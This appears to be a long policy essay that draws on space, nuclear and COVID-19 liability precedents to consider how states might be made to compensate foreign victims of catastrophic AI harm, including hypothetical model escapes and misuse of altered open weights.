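Suppose an American company trains a model in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and publishes the weights. Someone in Brazil removes the safeguards and runs the altered model on local servers. It attacks Kenya's banks and mobile payment systems and does $10 billion of damage. The United States would be liable under the company seat test, the Emirates under the place of training test, and Brazil under the place of deployment test. Under the control test, Brazil would be liable if control were judged only at the moment of the attack, and the United States if it were judged at the last moment when anyone could have kept the model from spreading.

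The convention would make all three states jointly liable. Kenya could demand the full $10 billion from the United States, which would then have to recover the others' shares. If the three had agreed on 60% for the United States, 30% for Brazil and 10% for the Emirates, the United States would end up paying $6 billion, or $9 billion if Brazil refused to contribute. Kenya would be fully compensated in both cases, because joint liability moves the risk of non-payment from the victim to the other liable states.

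Brazil would have good reason to reject such a treaty, though. Any country with a capable programmer and a few rented servers could owe billions over work that its government had almost no chance of noticing. The Emirates would have a similar complaint. Li, who writes about AI on board spacecraft, proposes extending the term "launching State" to more of those involved, but he also questions whether it is fair to hold a state that only supplied the launch site liable for AI decisions it could not control.

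A graded rule would probably work better. The state where the company has its seat would be strictly liable, since it can license the developer and decide whether to allow the release. The state that hosted the training would pay only if the first state did not. The convention already has a similar rule for international organisations. A claimant must first seek compensation from the organisation, and can turn to its member states if the organisation has not paid within six months. The state where someone altered the model would be liable only for its own lack of due diligence, for example if Brazil had ignored a warning about the servers. In the example, the United States would owe the $10 billion and could recover part of it from Brazil only by proving such a failure.

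Secondary liability for the host would be useful if the United States refused to join. Kenya could then claim from the Emirates, provided the Emirates had joined. A Gulf government that expected such claims would want an indemnity or a right of inspection before it let an American company train models there. But host liability would put little pressure on a country that could do all its training at home, as the United States and China largely can.

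The company seat test also needs a safeguard, because a developer could evade it by registering a subsidiary in a small country that collects fees but could not pay damages. The treaty could instead define the home state as the one where the people who direct the training do their work, or it could count the parent company's state as a home state as well.

### Open and stolen weights

A launching state remains liable for a satellite for as long as any piece of it can fall. If the same rule applied to an openly released AI model, the home state would be liable for harm caused by any altered copy, possibly decades later. This would give the state a strong reason to forbid all open releases, including useful, low-risk ones.

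A treaty could limit the liability according to where the dangerous ability came from. If the original model could already carry out the attack and the person in Brazil had only removed its refusals, the United States would remain liable, because its government should have expected someone to do that. If a Brazilian company had further trained a harmless model for months so that it could break into banks, it would be more accurate to call Brazil the home state of the new model. Experts could test a copy of the original with its safeguards removed, though they would sometimes disagree about how much the later training had added.

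The United States might also argue that its release made no difference because equally capable models were already available for free. A court should be wary of this defence, because if two countries had each released such a model, each could point to the other's and the victim would recover compensation from neither.

A home state would find it harder to accept liability for stolen weights than for an open release, since its developer never agreed to share them. A literal copy of the convention would still leave the state liable, because the convention has no defence based on what third parties do. There is a case for keeping this rule, since the home state can order its developers to guard their weights, whereas a hospital in Kenya can do nothing about security in a Californian laboratory. A defence of theft would also be easy to abuse, because a careless developer could claim that someone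 had stolen its model.

The rule would be intolerable if a rival government could steal a model, cause a disaster and leave the home state with the bill. A treaty could address this by requiring the home state to compensate third countries first and giving it a claim against the thief. If the thief was a foreign intelligence agency, the ordinary rules would attribute its conduct to its own state, so no new liability rule would be needed. A state that stole the weights and then suffered an accident with them should receive no compensation. The convention's defence for intentional or grossly negligent conduct by the claimant would probably cover that case, but it would be better for the treaty to say so explicitly.

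### What counts as damage

States drafted the convention with falling metal in mind. Pedrazzi says lawyers still debate whether it covers harm without physical impact, such as from radio waves. An AI treaty that copied its definition of damage would cover deaths in a hospital whose computers had failed, but might not cover the loss of the hospital's records. The treaty's definition would have to include damage to data and the interruption of essential services. It should also include the reasonable cost of investigation and cleanup, so that no claimant would have to repeat Canada's argument.

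A broader definition needs a threshold for how serious the harm must be. Satellites rarely hit anything, whereas people use AI systems billions of times a day and some of the answers cause harm. Without a threshold, governments could bring claims over bad medical advice or a faulty translation. The thresholds in the Future of Life Institute's model bill offer a starting point, though $1 billion of property damage may be too high for a small country.

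An AI liability treaty would not cover some harms because nobody could trace them to one model. Dembling reports that the US State Department did not think the Space Liability Convention covered damage to the ozone layer from space launches, because the effect was too indirect. Job losses or a gradual loss of trust in elections caused by AI would raise the same difficulty.

### Why the superpowers agreed, and what AI lacks

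The United States and the Soviet Union were competing in space when they accepted this rule, which makes the convention an encouraging precedent for the United States and China. The negotiations were slow. Reis (1978), the chief American negotiator from 1967, recalls in *Some Reflection on the Liability Convention for Outer Space* that the United States first proposed a liability treaty in 1963, and that the Soviet Union preferred to let Hungary put forward proposals. He says the United States insisted on liability without fault because a victim would have no practical chance of proving negligence in another country's launch. The Hungarian draft would have excused launching states from liability in natural disasters and let their own law determine the compensation. India brought the main parties together in New Delhi in 1969 to break a deadlock, and an Austrian diplomat helped settle the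 details.

Moscow's reasons are less well documented, but several things must have made the treaty easier to accept. The expected cost was low, since falling objects had done almost no damage. Each superpower's satellites passed over the other's territory, so each could expect to be a claimant as well as a defendant. Governments carried out the launches themselves, so they did not have to answer for companies they barely supervised. The treaty also placed no limit on how many satellites either side could launch or what they could carry, and neither side had to obey an award against it.

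AI shares some of these conditions. American and Chinese models could each do great damage in the other country, so both countries would gain something from a right to compensation. They could also agree to non-binding awards, though a smaller share of the compensation would then be collected, which would weaken the incentive to restrain developers.

The most important condition that AI lacks is a low expected cost. In most plausible accidents, a superpower that signed the convention would have owed a few million dollars, whereas under an AI treaty it could owe hundreds of billions. Private companies also do most AI development, and they can lobby against a treaty. Investigators may struggle to tell whose AI agent broke into a network, whereas they could use radar to identify whose satellite was falling.

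The superpowers also signed the convention before either had caused a serious accident abroad, when neither knew which of them would pay first. The AI incidents disclosed in 2026 mostly involved American companies, so American negotiators would expect the first claims to be against the United States. Reis thought that space powers would treat claims fairly because they needed the cooperation of the international community. AI companies need foreign customers, but they can train a model without other countries' consent. A treaty limited to escapes from laboratories, with a ceiling on compensation, would be closer to the 1972 bargain than one that covered every catastrophe.

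The Cosmos 954 case can be set beside Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel on the same five points:

| | Cosmos 954 |
|---|---|
| Who claimed | Canada, against the Soviet Union |
| Standard | Absolute liability under the 1972 convention, which the Soviet Union never admitted applied |
| Proof | Recovered debris and Soviet admissions that it came from the satellite |
| Payment | C$3 million in 1981, on a claim of about C$6 million |
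| Change in conduct | A safer reactor design from 1980, before the settlement; UN principles on nuclear power in space in 1992 |

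## Chernobyl and the nuclear liability treaties

Eight years after Cosmos 954 scattered reactor debris over Canada, the Soviet Union had a far worse nuclear accident at Chernobyl, but no country brought a formal claim against it. Governments had agreed that states should pay for damage from falling satellites, but for nuclear power stations they chose to make the plant's operator liable, up to a limit. They could make the same choice for AI.

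### The accident and the losses abroad

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of how long it could keep producing electricity after a power cut. The operators had switched off the emergency cooling system. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* attributes the accident to a flawed design as well as the operators' mistakes. Other countries learned of the accident from their own instruments. Two days later, a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant set off a radiation alarm, and monitoring stations across Sweden recorded unusually high radiation.

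As the fallout spread, governments banned the sale of milk from grazing cows, and the European Community stopped importing fresh food from Eastern Europe. Britain restricted sheep sales from some upland farms until 2012. Estimates of the losses outside the Soviet Union are patchy. The early ones appear in Malone's 1987 law article, *The Chernobyl Accident*. Italian farmers said in May 1986 that they were losing $3.3 million a day, Austrian farmers asked their government for nearly $5.5 million, and the West German government thought its country's damage might run into billions. In a chapter of *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the OECD agency's lawyer Julia Schwartz puts the total cost over twenty years at hundreds of billions of dollars, though the worst of the damage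 was in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia.

The Soviet Union refused to pay foreign victims anything. Farmers in Western Europe had to rely on their own governments.

### Why no state claimed

According to Malone, West Germany demanded payment from the Soviet Union after Chernobyl because West German law required the government to compensate its farmers, and the European Parliament also called on the Soviet Union to pay. Swedish officials studied a lawsuit and concluded that it probably wasn't possible. The state of Oregon announced that it would bill the Soviet Union $73,000 for testing air, water and vegetables, and an Italian farmer sued in an Italian court for $730.

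Unlike Canada in 1978, these claimants had no treaty to rely on. Western European countries had concluded the Paris Convention on nuclear liability in 1960, and a wider group had concluded the Vienna Convention in 1963, but the Soviet Union had joined neither. Soviet membership of the Vienna Convention would have done little for West Germany or Sweden, because they belonged to the Paris Convention and neither treaty covered damage in the other's member countries. The Vienna Convention also required operators to cover only $5 million, at the 1963 gold price.

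Without a treaty, a claimant would have had to rely on general international law, and lawyers disagreed about what that required. Phillip Trimble, a law professor, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* that countries had been held responsible for pollution across borders only under specific treaties. Malone thought the Soviet Union was certainly responsible, but that enforcement was virtually impossible. The Soviet Union had not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

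The Soviet government also denied that the release had harmed other countries. Much of those countries' loss came from precautionary bans, so the Soviet government could have argued that Western officials had caused it by overreacting. An AI claim could raise the same dispute if hospitals disconnected their computers because a model had escaped, but the model turned out never to have reached them.

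Lawyers often suggest that neighbours with reactors, such as Sweden and Britain, feared that a claim would set a precedent others could use against them. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly the countries' interests rather than statements by their ministers. Malone does report that Britain worried about precedent, but the worry was that Scandinavian countries might claim against it for acid rain. Austria does not fit the theory well. Its voters had rejected the country's only nuclear power plant in 1978, so it had no reactor to protect, yet it also made no claim.

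Politics probably mattered too. Western governments wanted Soviet cooperation on reactor safety, and in August 1986 Soviet scientists gave the IAEA an unexpectedly frank account of the accident. A long legal fight might have ended that cooperation. According to the United Nations' *The persistent legacy of the Chernobyl disaster*, the Soviet government acknowledged in 1990 that it needed international assistance. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991. Foreign governments later helped pay for a new steel cover over the reactor, which cost about €1.5 billion.

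Claims of this kind might do better today. Suttenberg (2016) imagines a French reactor accident that contaminates Germany and argues that Germany should be able to recover from France the clean-up costs that the operator's liability does not cover. He expects this to take years of complicated litigation.

### How operator liability works

The nuclear treaties grew out of the industry's fear of lawsuits. In the 1950s, companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt the owner and its suppliers. Governments wanted both nuclear power and some protection for the public, so they agreed to terms that benefited both the industry and the public.

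A plant's operator is strictly liable, and victims cannot sue anyone else, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Lawyers call this rule channelling. In return, a country may cap what the operator owes, and the operator must carry insurance or other security up to the required amount. Claims usually expire after ten years, or thirty for injuries under the newer treaties. Foreign victims have the same rights as local ones, but they must generally sue in the country where the accident happened. Under a similar rule for AI, a Kenyan hospital damaged by a Chinese model would have to sue in China.

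After Chernobyl, some governments argued for replacing or supplementing this system with state liability, because only a state could pay for an accident that large. Others wanted to keep liability with the operator. According to Schwartz, the negotiators kept the operator liable but provided for public money to supplement the operator's compensation. In 1988 they also linked the Paris and Vienna systems through a protocol, which let victims in a country under one system claim for an accident in a country under the other if both countries had joined the protocol.

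The amounts below are the lowest caps a member may normally set. The Paris figures, which have applied since January 2022, come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). The others come from WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), an industry fact sheet. Some amounts are in special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund unit worth about $1.40.

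| Treaty | Minimum operator liability | Public money | Membership of the three powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention with its Brussels supplement | €700 million | Up to €500 million from the operator's state and €300 million from all members | None |
| Vienna Convention, 1963 | $5 million at the 1963 gold price | None required | Russia |
| Vienna Convention, revised 1997 | About $420 million | The state may provide up to half of this | None |
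| Convention on Supplementary Compensation, 1997 | About $420 million, which the state may partly provide | A shared fund of about $185 million or more | United States |

The size of the shared fund depends on its members' nuclear capacity. The $185 million figure is based on 400 gigawatts of thermal capacity, the minimum for the convention to take effect.

China belongs to none of these treaties, though WNTI reports that its national law has similar principles. The United States, Russia and China therefore have no nuclear liability treaty in common. If an accident in one of them harmed people in another, the victims would be in roughly the same position as Swedish farmers after Chernobyl.

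### What the caps would cover

These amounts are small compared with the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, evacuees had received more than ¥11 trillion (roughly $70 billion) in compensation by late 2025. The full €1.5 billion available under the Paris and Brussels treaties would have covered 2% to 3% of that, and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation less than 1%. The Japanese government's 2023 estimate of the full cost, including decontamination and dismantling the reactors, was about twice as high, at ¥23.4 trillion, which would roughly halve these percentages.

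The association, which represents the industry, argues that the Japanese government inflated the bill by keeping people away from places with little radiation. Even if half the compensation was unnecessary, the rest would still be about twenty times the Paris and Brussels limit. Insurers have suggested they could provide another $10 billion to $15 billion of cover for catastrophic accidents, at a cost of 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

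Japanese law did not cap the liability of Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, so victims had a right to full compensation. But Tepco did not have enough money to pay them without help from the state. The government set up a body to advance the money, and Tepco and the other nuclear utilities pay contributions to it.

The International Law Commission's 2006 principles set a similar order of payment for hazardous activities in general. The operator, defined as the person in command or control of the activity when the incident happens, is liable first. The state should require the operator to carry financial security and, where appropriate, should set up an industry-wide fund. If these are not enough, the state should ensure that additional money is available. The principles are not binding and specify no amount, so a government could accept them without agreeing to pay a foreign victim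 anything definite.

The Commission's definition of an operator would fit the developer of a model that escapes during a laboratory test, since the developer controls the test. If someone else downloaded and altered the model, that person would probably be the operator, and might have no money or be impossible to find.

### What made reactors safer

Reactors became safer after 1986, but compensation had little to do with it. Within a few years, Soviet engineers modified the other Chernobyl-type reactors, using more enriched fuel, extra neutron absorbers and faster shutdown systems. Their government faced no legal claim, but it had lost a reactor and evacuated a city, and it still depended on more than a dozen reactors of the same design.

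Governments first adopted a treaty on notification, within five months of the accident. It requires a state to report a nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours. In his chapter of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, the German nuclear lawyer Norbert Pelzer finds a serious gap in the treaty, because the state where the accident happens decides whether the release could matter to another country's safety. The Soviet Union had denied any harmful effect abroad, so he thinks it would probably not have reported the accident even if the treaty had been in force. An AI treaty would need an objective trigger, such as any unauthorised access to a foreign network. Without one, a government could treat an incident like the Medicare breach as too minor to report.

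The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. Members report on their own reactors and question each other's reports at regular meetings, but a bad review carries no penalty. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it, so these rivals have accepted peer review of their reactors without accepting liability to one another. The reviews can be very polite. One account of the April 2026 meeting, which 87 members attended, is titled *The Chinese national report received high praise from all parties* (2026). In 2015 members declined to adopt a Swiss amendment that would have made some safety improvements binding, and issued a declaration instead.

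Plant operators founded an association in Moscow in 1989 to inspect each other's plants. They had a commercial reason, because an accident anywhere could turn voters against all reactors, as in Italy, which shut its nuclear plants after a 1987 referendum. Political pressure from outside also helped. The European Union made Lithuania agree to close its two Chernobyl-type reactors as a condition of membership.

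Liability may have helped indirectly. Western companies were reluctant to work on Soviet-designed reactors if an accident could expose them to lawsuits, and channelling protected them. Insurers also inspect the plants they cover. The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* says in its preamble that a worldwide liability system would encourage cooperation on safety, but this was the negotiators' hope, not a finding. The evidence from Japan is discouraging. In 2008 Tepco calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit Fukushima, yet it put off building defences even though its liability was unlimited.

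### Applying the nuclear model to AI

Tran considers this layered system a possible model for AI, with other states as the last guarantor. Strict liability appeals to her because victims can rarely find out why an opaque system failed. A pooled fund could also compensate people when harm is delayed or hard to trace to one company. She points out that the international scheme for COVID-19 vaccine injuries paid without proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts.

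Her main difficulty with copying the nuclear treaties is deciding who should be liable. A nuclear plant has one operator, usually a large company, whereas an AI product may involve several firms, as in her example of a Southeast Asian chatbot built on an American model. If a treaty channels liability to the local firm, that firm may be unable to compensate victims. Channelling it to the model's developer would make the developer liable for uses it never saw. Even in the nuclear case, Germany and Austria objected during the Paris negotiations to putting all liability on the operator, partly because a negligent supplier would escape liability.

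Tran also expects resistance from states. Countries with small nuclear industries did not want to pay for accidents in countries with large ones, and the AI industry is even more concentrated. She thinks competition between the United States and China would encourage both to leave other countries with the cost of their risks, while secrecy would make each doubt the other's reports. She still concludes that an effective system would probably need to combine strict liability, channelling, pooled funds and international risk-sharing.

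The Convention on Supplementary Compensation offers a way to deal with the smaller countries, because members with more reactors pay more. About 90% of the shared fund depends on nuclear capacity. In January 2026 its members adopted an amendment that would excuse countries without reactors from contributing, though every member must ratify it before it takes effect. The British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) calculates that this would cost the fund only about £4,000. An AI fund could base contributions on the computing power each country's developers use for training. It could also copy the convention's rule that reserves half of the shared fund for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

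### A fund facing a $100 billion loss

Suppose an American developer's model escapes and does $100 billion of damage, 80% of it abroad. At the Paris and Brussels limits, victims would receive less than 2% of their losses. An AI fund would need much higher limits, for example these:

| Who pays | Limit |
|---|---|
| The developer, through insurance and its own assets | $20 billion |
| Other frontier developers, through a levy after the accident | $10 billion |
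| The home state | $30 billion |
| Other member states | $15 billion |
| Nobody (the victims bear it) | $25 billion |

If the fund treated all victims equally, each would recover 75% of their loss. The home state would pay $24 billion of the $80 billion of foreign harm, a collection rate (k) of 0.3. In the earlier example, with the same share of harm abroad, the government gained from restraint only once k reached 0.5. If the home state also had to cover the remaining $25 billion, k would rise to 0.55. A fund can therefore compensate victims fairly well and still leave the home state with too little reason to restrain its developers.

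The developer's incentive has similar problems. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of this accident from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. A developer that paid only the first $20 billion of any loss would save $100 million, so it would not buy the precaution if it cost $300 million. If ten developers shared that first $20 billion equally, one that took the precaution would save only $10 million, so it would not buy the precaution even for $50 million. Pooling and the cap both weaken the incentive to take care, but in this example the cap weakens it more.

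Charging riskier developers more, as with the levy described earlier, would restore some of the incentive if the fund's managers could tell which developers were riskier. Near misses would give them some evidence. The managers could also recover money from a developer that had ignored their safety conditions.

The levy on other developers might also encourage safety. If nine of them shared the $10 billion, each would owe about $1.1 billion for a competitor's mistake, so each would want that competitor inspected. American reactor owners, who can similarly owe more than $150 million per reactor after an accident at someone else's plant, do inspect one another. But AI developers guard their methods closely and would be reluctant to admit a rival's engineers. An American laboratory would be especially unlikely to admit Chinese engineers.

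The fund would also need the main home states as members. The Brussels treaty pays only when an operator in a member country is liable. Under the same rule, the fund would pay nothing for this accident if the United States had not joined. Members could instead agree to compensate their own victims wherever the model came from, which would be useful insurance but would put no pressure on the United States.

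On the five points used for the earlier cases, Chernobyl compares as follows:

| | Chernobyl |
|---|---|
| Who claimed | No state formally, though West Germany demanded payment |
| Standard | No court or tribunal decided; the Soviet Union had joined neither nuclear liability treaty |
| Proof | Radiation readings across Europe; the Soviet Union denied harm abroad |
| Payment | Nothing from the Soviet Union to foreign victims |
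| Change in conduct | Safer reactors, a duty to notify and peer review, none of them due to a claim |

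## The COVID-19 claims against China

Almost seven years after the first cases of COVID-19, scientists and governments still disagree about where the virus came from, whereas everyone knew which reactor had exploded at Chernobyl. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. China denies any fault and holds most of the evidence. No country has brought a claim against it in an international court. In 2025 the state of Missouri won a judgment of about $24 billion against China in a US federal court, but nothing suggests that it had collected any of the money by November 2026.

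### What a claimant would have to prove

Critics accuse China of warning the world too late and of letting the virus escape from a laboratory. China could be responsible for a late warning even if the virus came from a wild animal.

The claim that China warned other countries too late rests on the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international health emergency, and must then keep supplying accurate information. A claimant would have to show when Chinese officials knew enough to make that assessment, and that they reported the event late or falsely.

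Wuhan's health authority published a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and WHO staff found it online. China confirmed the cluster to the WHO on 3 January but did not acknowledge until 20 January that the virus spread between people. In its *Memorandum and Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri accepted evidence that Wuhan hospitals had quarantined staff by 25 December and that officials had a nearly complete genome of the virus on 27 December. But China did not take part in the case, so nobody challenged this evidence.

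William Dodge, an American law professor, objects in *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* that the court treated all the Chinese defendants as one. He cites a 2020 American intelligence report which found that local officials had hidden information from Beijing. That distinction would be a weaker defense in an international court, because local officials are organs of the state too.

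Proving how much damage the delay caused would be harder. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its restrictions a week earlier. The estimate does not show what other governments would have done with an extra week's warning. Many did little in February, when they already knew the virus spread between people.

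A claimant alleging a laboratory leak would first have to prove that the virus came from a laboratory, most likely the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. It would also have to prove a breach, since no treaty makes states strictly liable for escaped germs. If a tribunal treated the institute as an organ of the state, the institute's carelessness could be enough to establish a breach. Otherwise, the claimant would have to show that China had failed to supervise the laboratory with due diligence. Causation would be simpler to prove than in a claim over the late warning, because without the leak there would have been no pandemic.

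### The evidence on origin

The main evidence for an animal origin comes from the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild mammals. Many of the earliest known patients had worked at the market, visited it or lived nearby. Some samples from the market contained genetic material from both the virus and raccoon dogs, which can catch it. This does not prove that the raccoon dogs were infected, and nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

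The evidence for a leak is circumstantial. The institute held a large collection of bat coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak began. It was also a partner in a 2018 research proposal to give such viruses a feature resembling an unusual one in the pandemic virus. An American defense agency declined to fund the proposal. Nobody has published evidence that, before the outbreak, the institute had the virus or a relative close enough to have been its source.

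In June 2025 the WHO's expert group on origins concluded that the available evidence favored an animal source. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not supplied the early genetic sequences and laboratory safety records the group had requested. Among American intelligence agencies, the FBI favors a leak with moderate confidence, the Department of Energy and the CIA favor one with low confidence, and several others have favored natural exposure, also with low confidence. A claimant could not use the public evidence to prove a leak to the "clear and convincing" standard of the Trail Smelter tribunal.

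### Missouri's lawsuit

Missouri sued China, the Chinese Communist Party and seven other Chinese bodies in April 2020. It accused them of creating a public nuisance, conducting an abnormally dangerous activity, allowing the virus to spread and hoarding protective equipment.

American law on sovereign immunity protects foreign states from lawsuits unless an exception applies. One exception covers injuries, but courts apply it only if both the conduct and the injury took place in the United States. Another covers commercial activity with a direct effect there. In July 2022 Judge Stephen Limbaugh found in *Missouri ex rel Schmitt v PRC* (2022) that neither applied, and dismissed the whole case. In January 2024 an appeals court revived the claim that China had hoarded masks, because private companies can also buy them up. The claims about the outbreak itself remained barred.

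As under Australian law, victims of an AI catastrophe probably could not sue the developer's home state in an American court, because the state's failure to supervise the developer would be a governmental act in its own territory. They could still sue a private developer, just as some COVID-19 plaintiffs have sued a company. Dodge's *U.S. Covid Lawsuits Against China* describes how health workers in Florida sued the American subsidiary of PetroChina, an oil company, for allegedly buying masks on the Chinese government's behalf.

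Shortly before the hearing, Missouri switched its hoarding claim from tort to antitrust law. Dodge had pointed out that a Missouri court would probably have to apply Chinese law to a tort claim. Antitrust law avoided this problem and allowed the court to triple the damages.

On 7 March 2025 Limbaugh awarded Missouri $24,488,825,457. He accepted an expert's estimate that the hoarding would cost the state $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, added $123 million for overpriced equipment, and tripled the total. Interest at 3.91% adds more than $950 million a year. Dodge calls the calculation fanciful because the court did not separate the effect of the hoarding from other causes of the pandemic's spread in Missouri, such as the state's late stay-at-home order.

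In November 2025 another federal judge awarded Mississippi more than $25 billion on a similar claim. According to *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025), the award included a penalty of $1,000 for each item of equipment that China had allegedly hoarded. The penalty covered nearly 21 million items and made up most of the total. Dodge argues that American law forbids such penalties against foreign states. Mississippi dropped one of the original defendants, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, when the academy hired a lawyer.

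### The attempt to collect

Winning the lawsuit did not give Missouri access to China's property, because a foreign state's assets have an immunity that is separate from its immunity from suit, and broader. Missouri can seize Chinese government property only if the government used it to hoard protective equipment, the commercial activity at issue in the case. Dodge finds it hard to imagine any property that would qualify.

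Missouri officials have talked of seizing farmland. Chinese interests owned about 44,000 acres in the state at the end of 2023, according to The Independent's *Missouri plans to seize assets to make China pay a $24.5 billion* (2025). But Missouri can take only what the defendants own, and a private Chinese company's land does not belong to the Chinese government. Mondaq's Chinese-language legal analysis *从美国密苏里州诉中国案看国家财产执行豁免与中企风险防范* advises Chinese companies in America to keep records proving their independence and to avoid describing themselves as representatives of the Chinese state. If governments became liable for harm from AI, developers might have a similar reason to play down their ties to them.

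In November 2025 Missouri asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants, a step required before it could seize any property. It left out the Communist Party, the Wuhan institute and the Academy of Sciences, probably because it had originally served them by email, which Dodge considers invalid. Yet the commercial property of the institute and the academy had the least protection of any defendant's, because Missouri would not have needed to link it to the hoarding.

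China changed its approach in 2026. Berliner Zeitung's *Corona-Klage in Wuhan* reports that Chinese defendants have asked the American court to set the judgment aside, arguing that it had no jurisdiction. Missouri, which is still trying to collect, replies that they are too late. Bolado (2026), in *NJ Co. Says PPE Stockpiling Was Chinese Sovereign Activity*, reports that a company is also challenging the appeals court's view of hoarding. It has asked another appeals court to treat the stockpiling as a sovereign act, which would make the stockpiling immune.

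### China's countersuit

China says that it reported the outbreak promptly and that American courts have no authority over its response to the pandemic. On 30 April 2025 the city of Wuhan, the institute and the academy filed a defamation suit in a Chinese court against Missouri and two of its former attorneys general, and they later added the current one. They want a public apology and damages, according to Reuters' *Chinese court hears Covid-19 defamation case against US state of Missouri*. The South China Morning Post puts the damages at 356.44 billion yuan, or roughly $50 billion. The court held a hearing on 30 October 2026.

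The Chinese plaintiffs also face an immunity problem. Dodge explains in *China's Covid Countersuit* that China's own law allows suits against foreign states for injuries only if the act took place in China, and it isn't clear that Missouri did anything there. But the law also lets China reduce a foreign state's immunity if that state has reduced China's. If Missouri persuaded an American court to seize US Treasury securities owned by the Chinese government, China could respond by seizing American property, even if it didn't belong to Missouri. Dodge thinks both suits are largely symbolic. For AI, the exchange suggests that a powerful home state would answer a foreign judgment with its own claim.

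### Why no state went to an international court

China has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the International Health Regulations provide for arbitration only between states that agree to it. Some lawyers proposed using the WHO's constitution, which sends disputes about its interpretation or application to the court. A claimant would have had to present late notification under the regulations as a breach of the constitution itself. In 2006 the court rejected Congo's attempt to use the same clause against Rwanda.

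The political reasons are less certain, because governments have not explained why they made no claim. In early 2020 many of them needed Chinese masks and medicines. They may also have feared claims about their own conduct. In a comment that Dodge quotes, the lawyer Ted Folkman asks whether the United States should have been open to lawsuits in China for hoarding vaccines. A country that spread the virus to its neighbors by leaving its airports open could have faced a claim too.

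### What Australia's call for an inquiry cost

In April 2020 Australia called for an independent international inquiry into the pandemic but did not demand compensation. China's ambassador suggested in an interview that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China suspended beef imports from four Australian abattoirs and put tariffs of 80.5% on Australian barley. Over the following months it restricted imports of Australian wine, coal, cotton, timber and lobsters. The restrictions affected exports worth about A$20 billion a year.

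Australia lost much less than that, because barley growers and coal companies found other buyers. Winemakers had fewer alternatives, and their sales to China fell from more than A$1 billion a year to almost nothing. China kept buying Australian iron ore, which its steelmakers needed. It lifted most of the restrictions in 2023 and 2024, after Australia elected a new government.

China officially blamed dumping, pests and faulty labels, and it had begun investigating barley in 2018. But in November 2020 its embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, which included the call for an inquiry as well as older disputes such as Australia's ban on Huawei's 5G equipment. The call for an inquiry was therefore probably one cause of the restrictions, though nobody can say how much of the damage it caused.

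Australia could challenge the barley and wine tariffs at the World Trade Organization because both countries had accepted its system for settling disputes when they joined. Australia brought two cases there and dropped them as China removed the tariffs. No comparable system existed for claims over the pandemic. A state considering a claim over AI would likewise have to consider how the home state could retaliate against its exports. If that discouraged claims, the home state would expect to pay for less of the foreign harm.

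### What changed after the pandemic

In May 2020 the WHO's members, including China, agreed to an impartial review of the international response. A WHO team visited Wuhan in early 2021 but did not receive the raw data on the first 174 known patients. That July China rejected a plan for a second study that would have included laboratory audits. In early 2023 Chinese scientists uploaded genetic data from the Huanan market to an international database. They withdrew it after foreign researchers asked about it.

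The formal rules have changed more than access to the data has. In 2024 the WHO's members amended the health regulations to add a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, and a committee that helps governments comply but cannot impose penalties. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them and left the WHO in January 2026.

The WHO's members adopted a separate pandemic agreement in May 2025. It covers vaccine sharing and prevention, including laboratory safety. It can open for signature only after members adopt an annex on sharing pathogen samples, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

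Neither the amended regulations nor the agreement requires the country where a pandemic starts to compensate others, and the agreement allows arbitration only if both sides consent. A country that broke its obligations under either could still be responsible under the ordinary rules of state responsibility. Clearer duties on laboratory safety might help a future claimant show a breach, but the claimant would still need evidence and a court with jurisdiction.

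### Whether blame discouraged disclosure

Chinese officials were suppressing information about COVID-19 before anyone abroad threatened to sue. On 3 January 2020, ten weeks before the first American lawsuit, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease. China had also concealed cases of SARS, another coronavirus disease, in 2003. Local officials' fear of their superiors explains the early silence better than fear of foreign courts does.

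The threat of blame may have mattered more later. When China rejected the laboratory audits in 2021, its officials complained that other countries had politicized the search for the origin. By then American politicians were openly demanding compensation. The threat may have made China less willing to disclose what it knew, but China may also have refused because its government was already secretive or knew of something damaging in the records. No public document shows that Chinese officials withheld data because of a possible claim.

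Disclosure can harm a country even when no one accuses it of wrongdoing. South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that these countries were punishing it for good science. Under a liability treaty, a country that disclosed a problem might also have to pay compensation.

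### Records in an AI case

The dispute over COVID-19 depends on hospital files, virus samples and laboratory notebooks in China. An AI claim would depend just as heavily on the developer's records, because a victim can rarely tell from its own records which model caused the harm.

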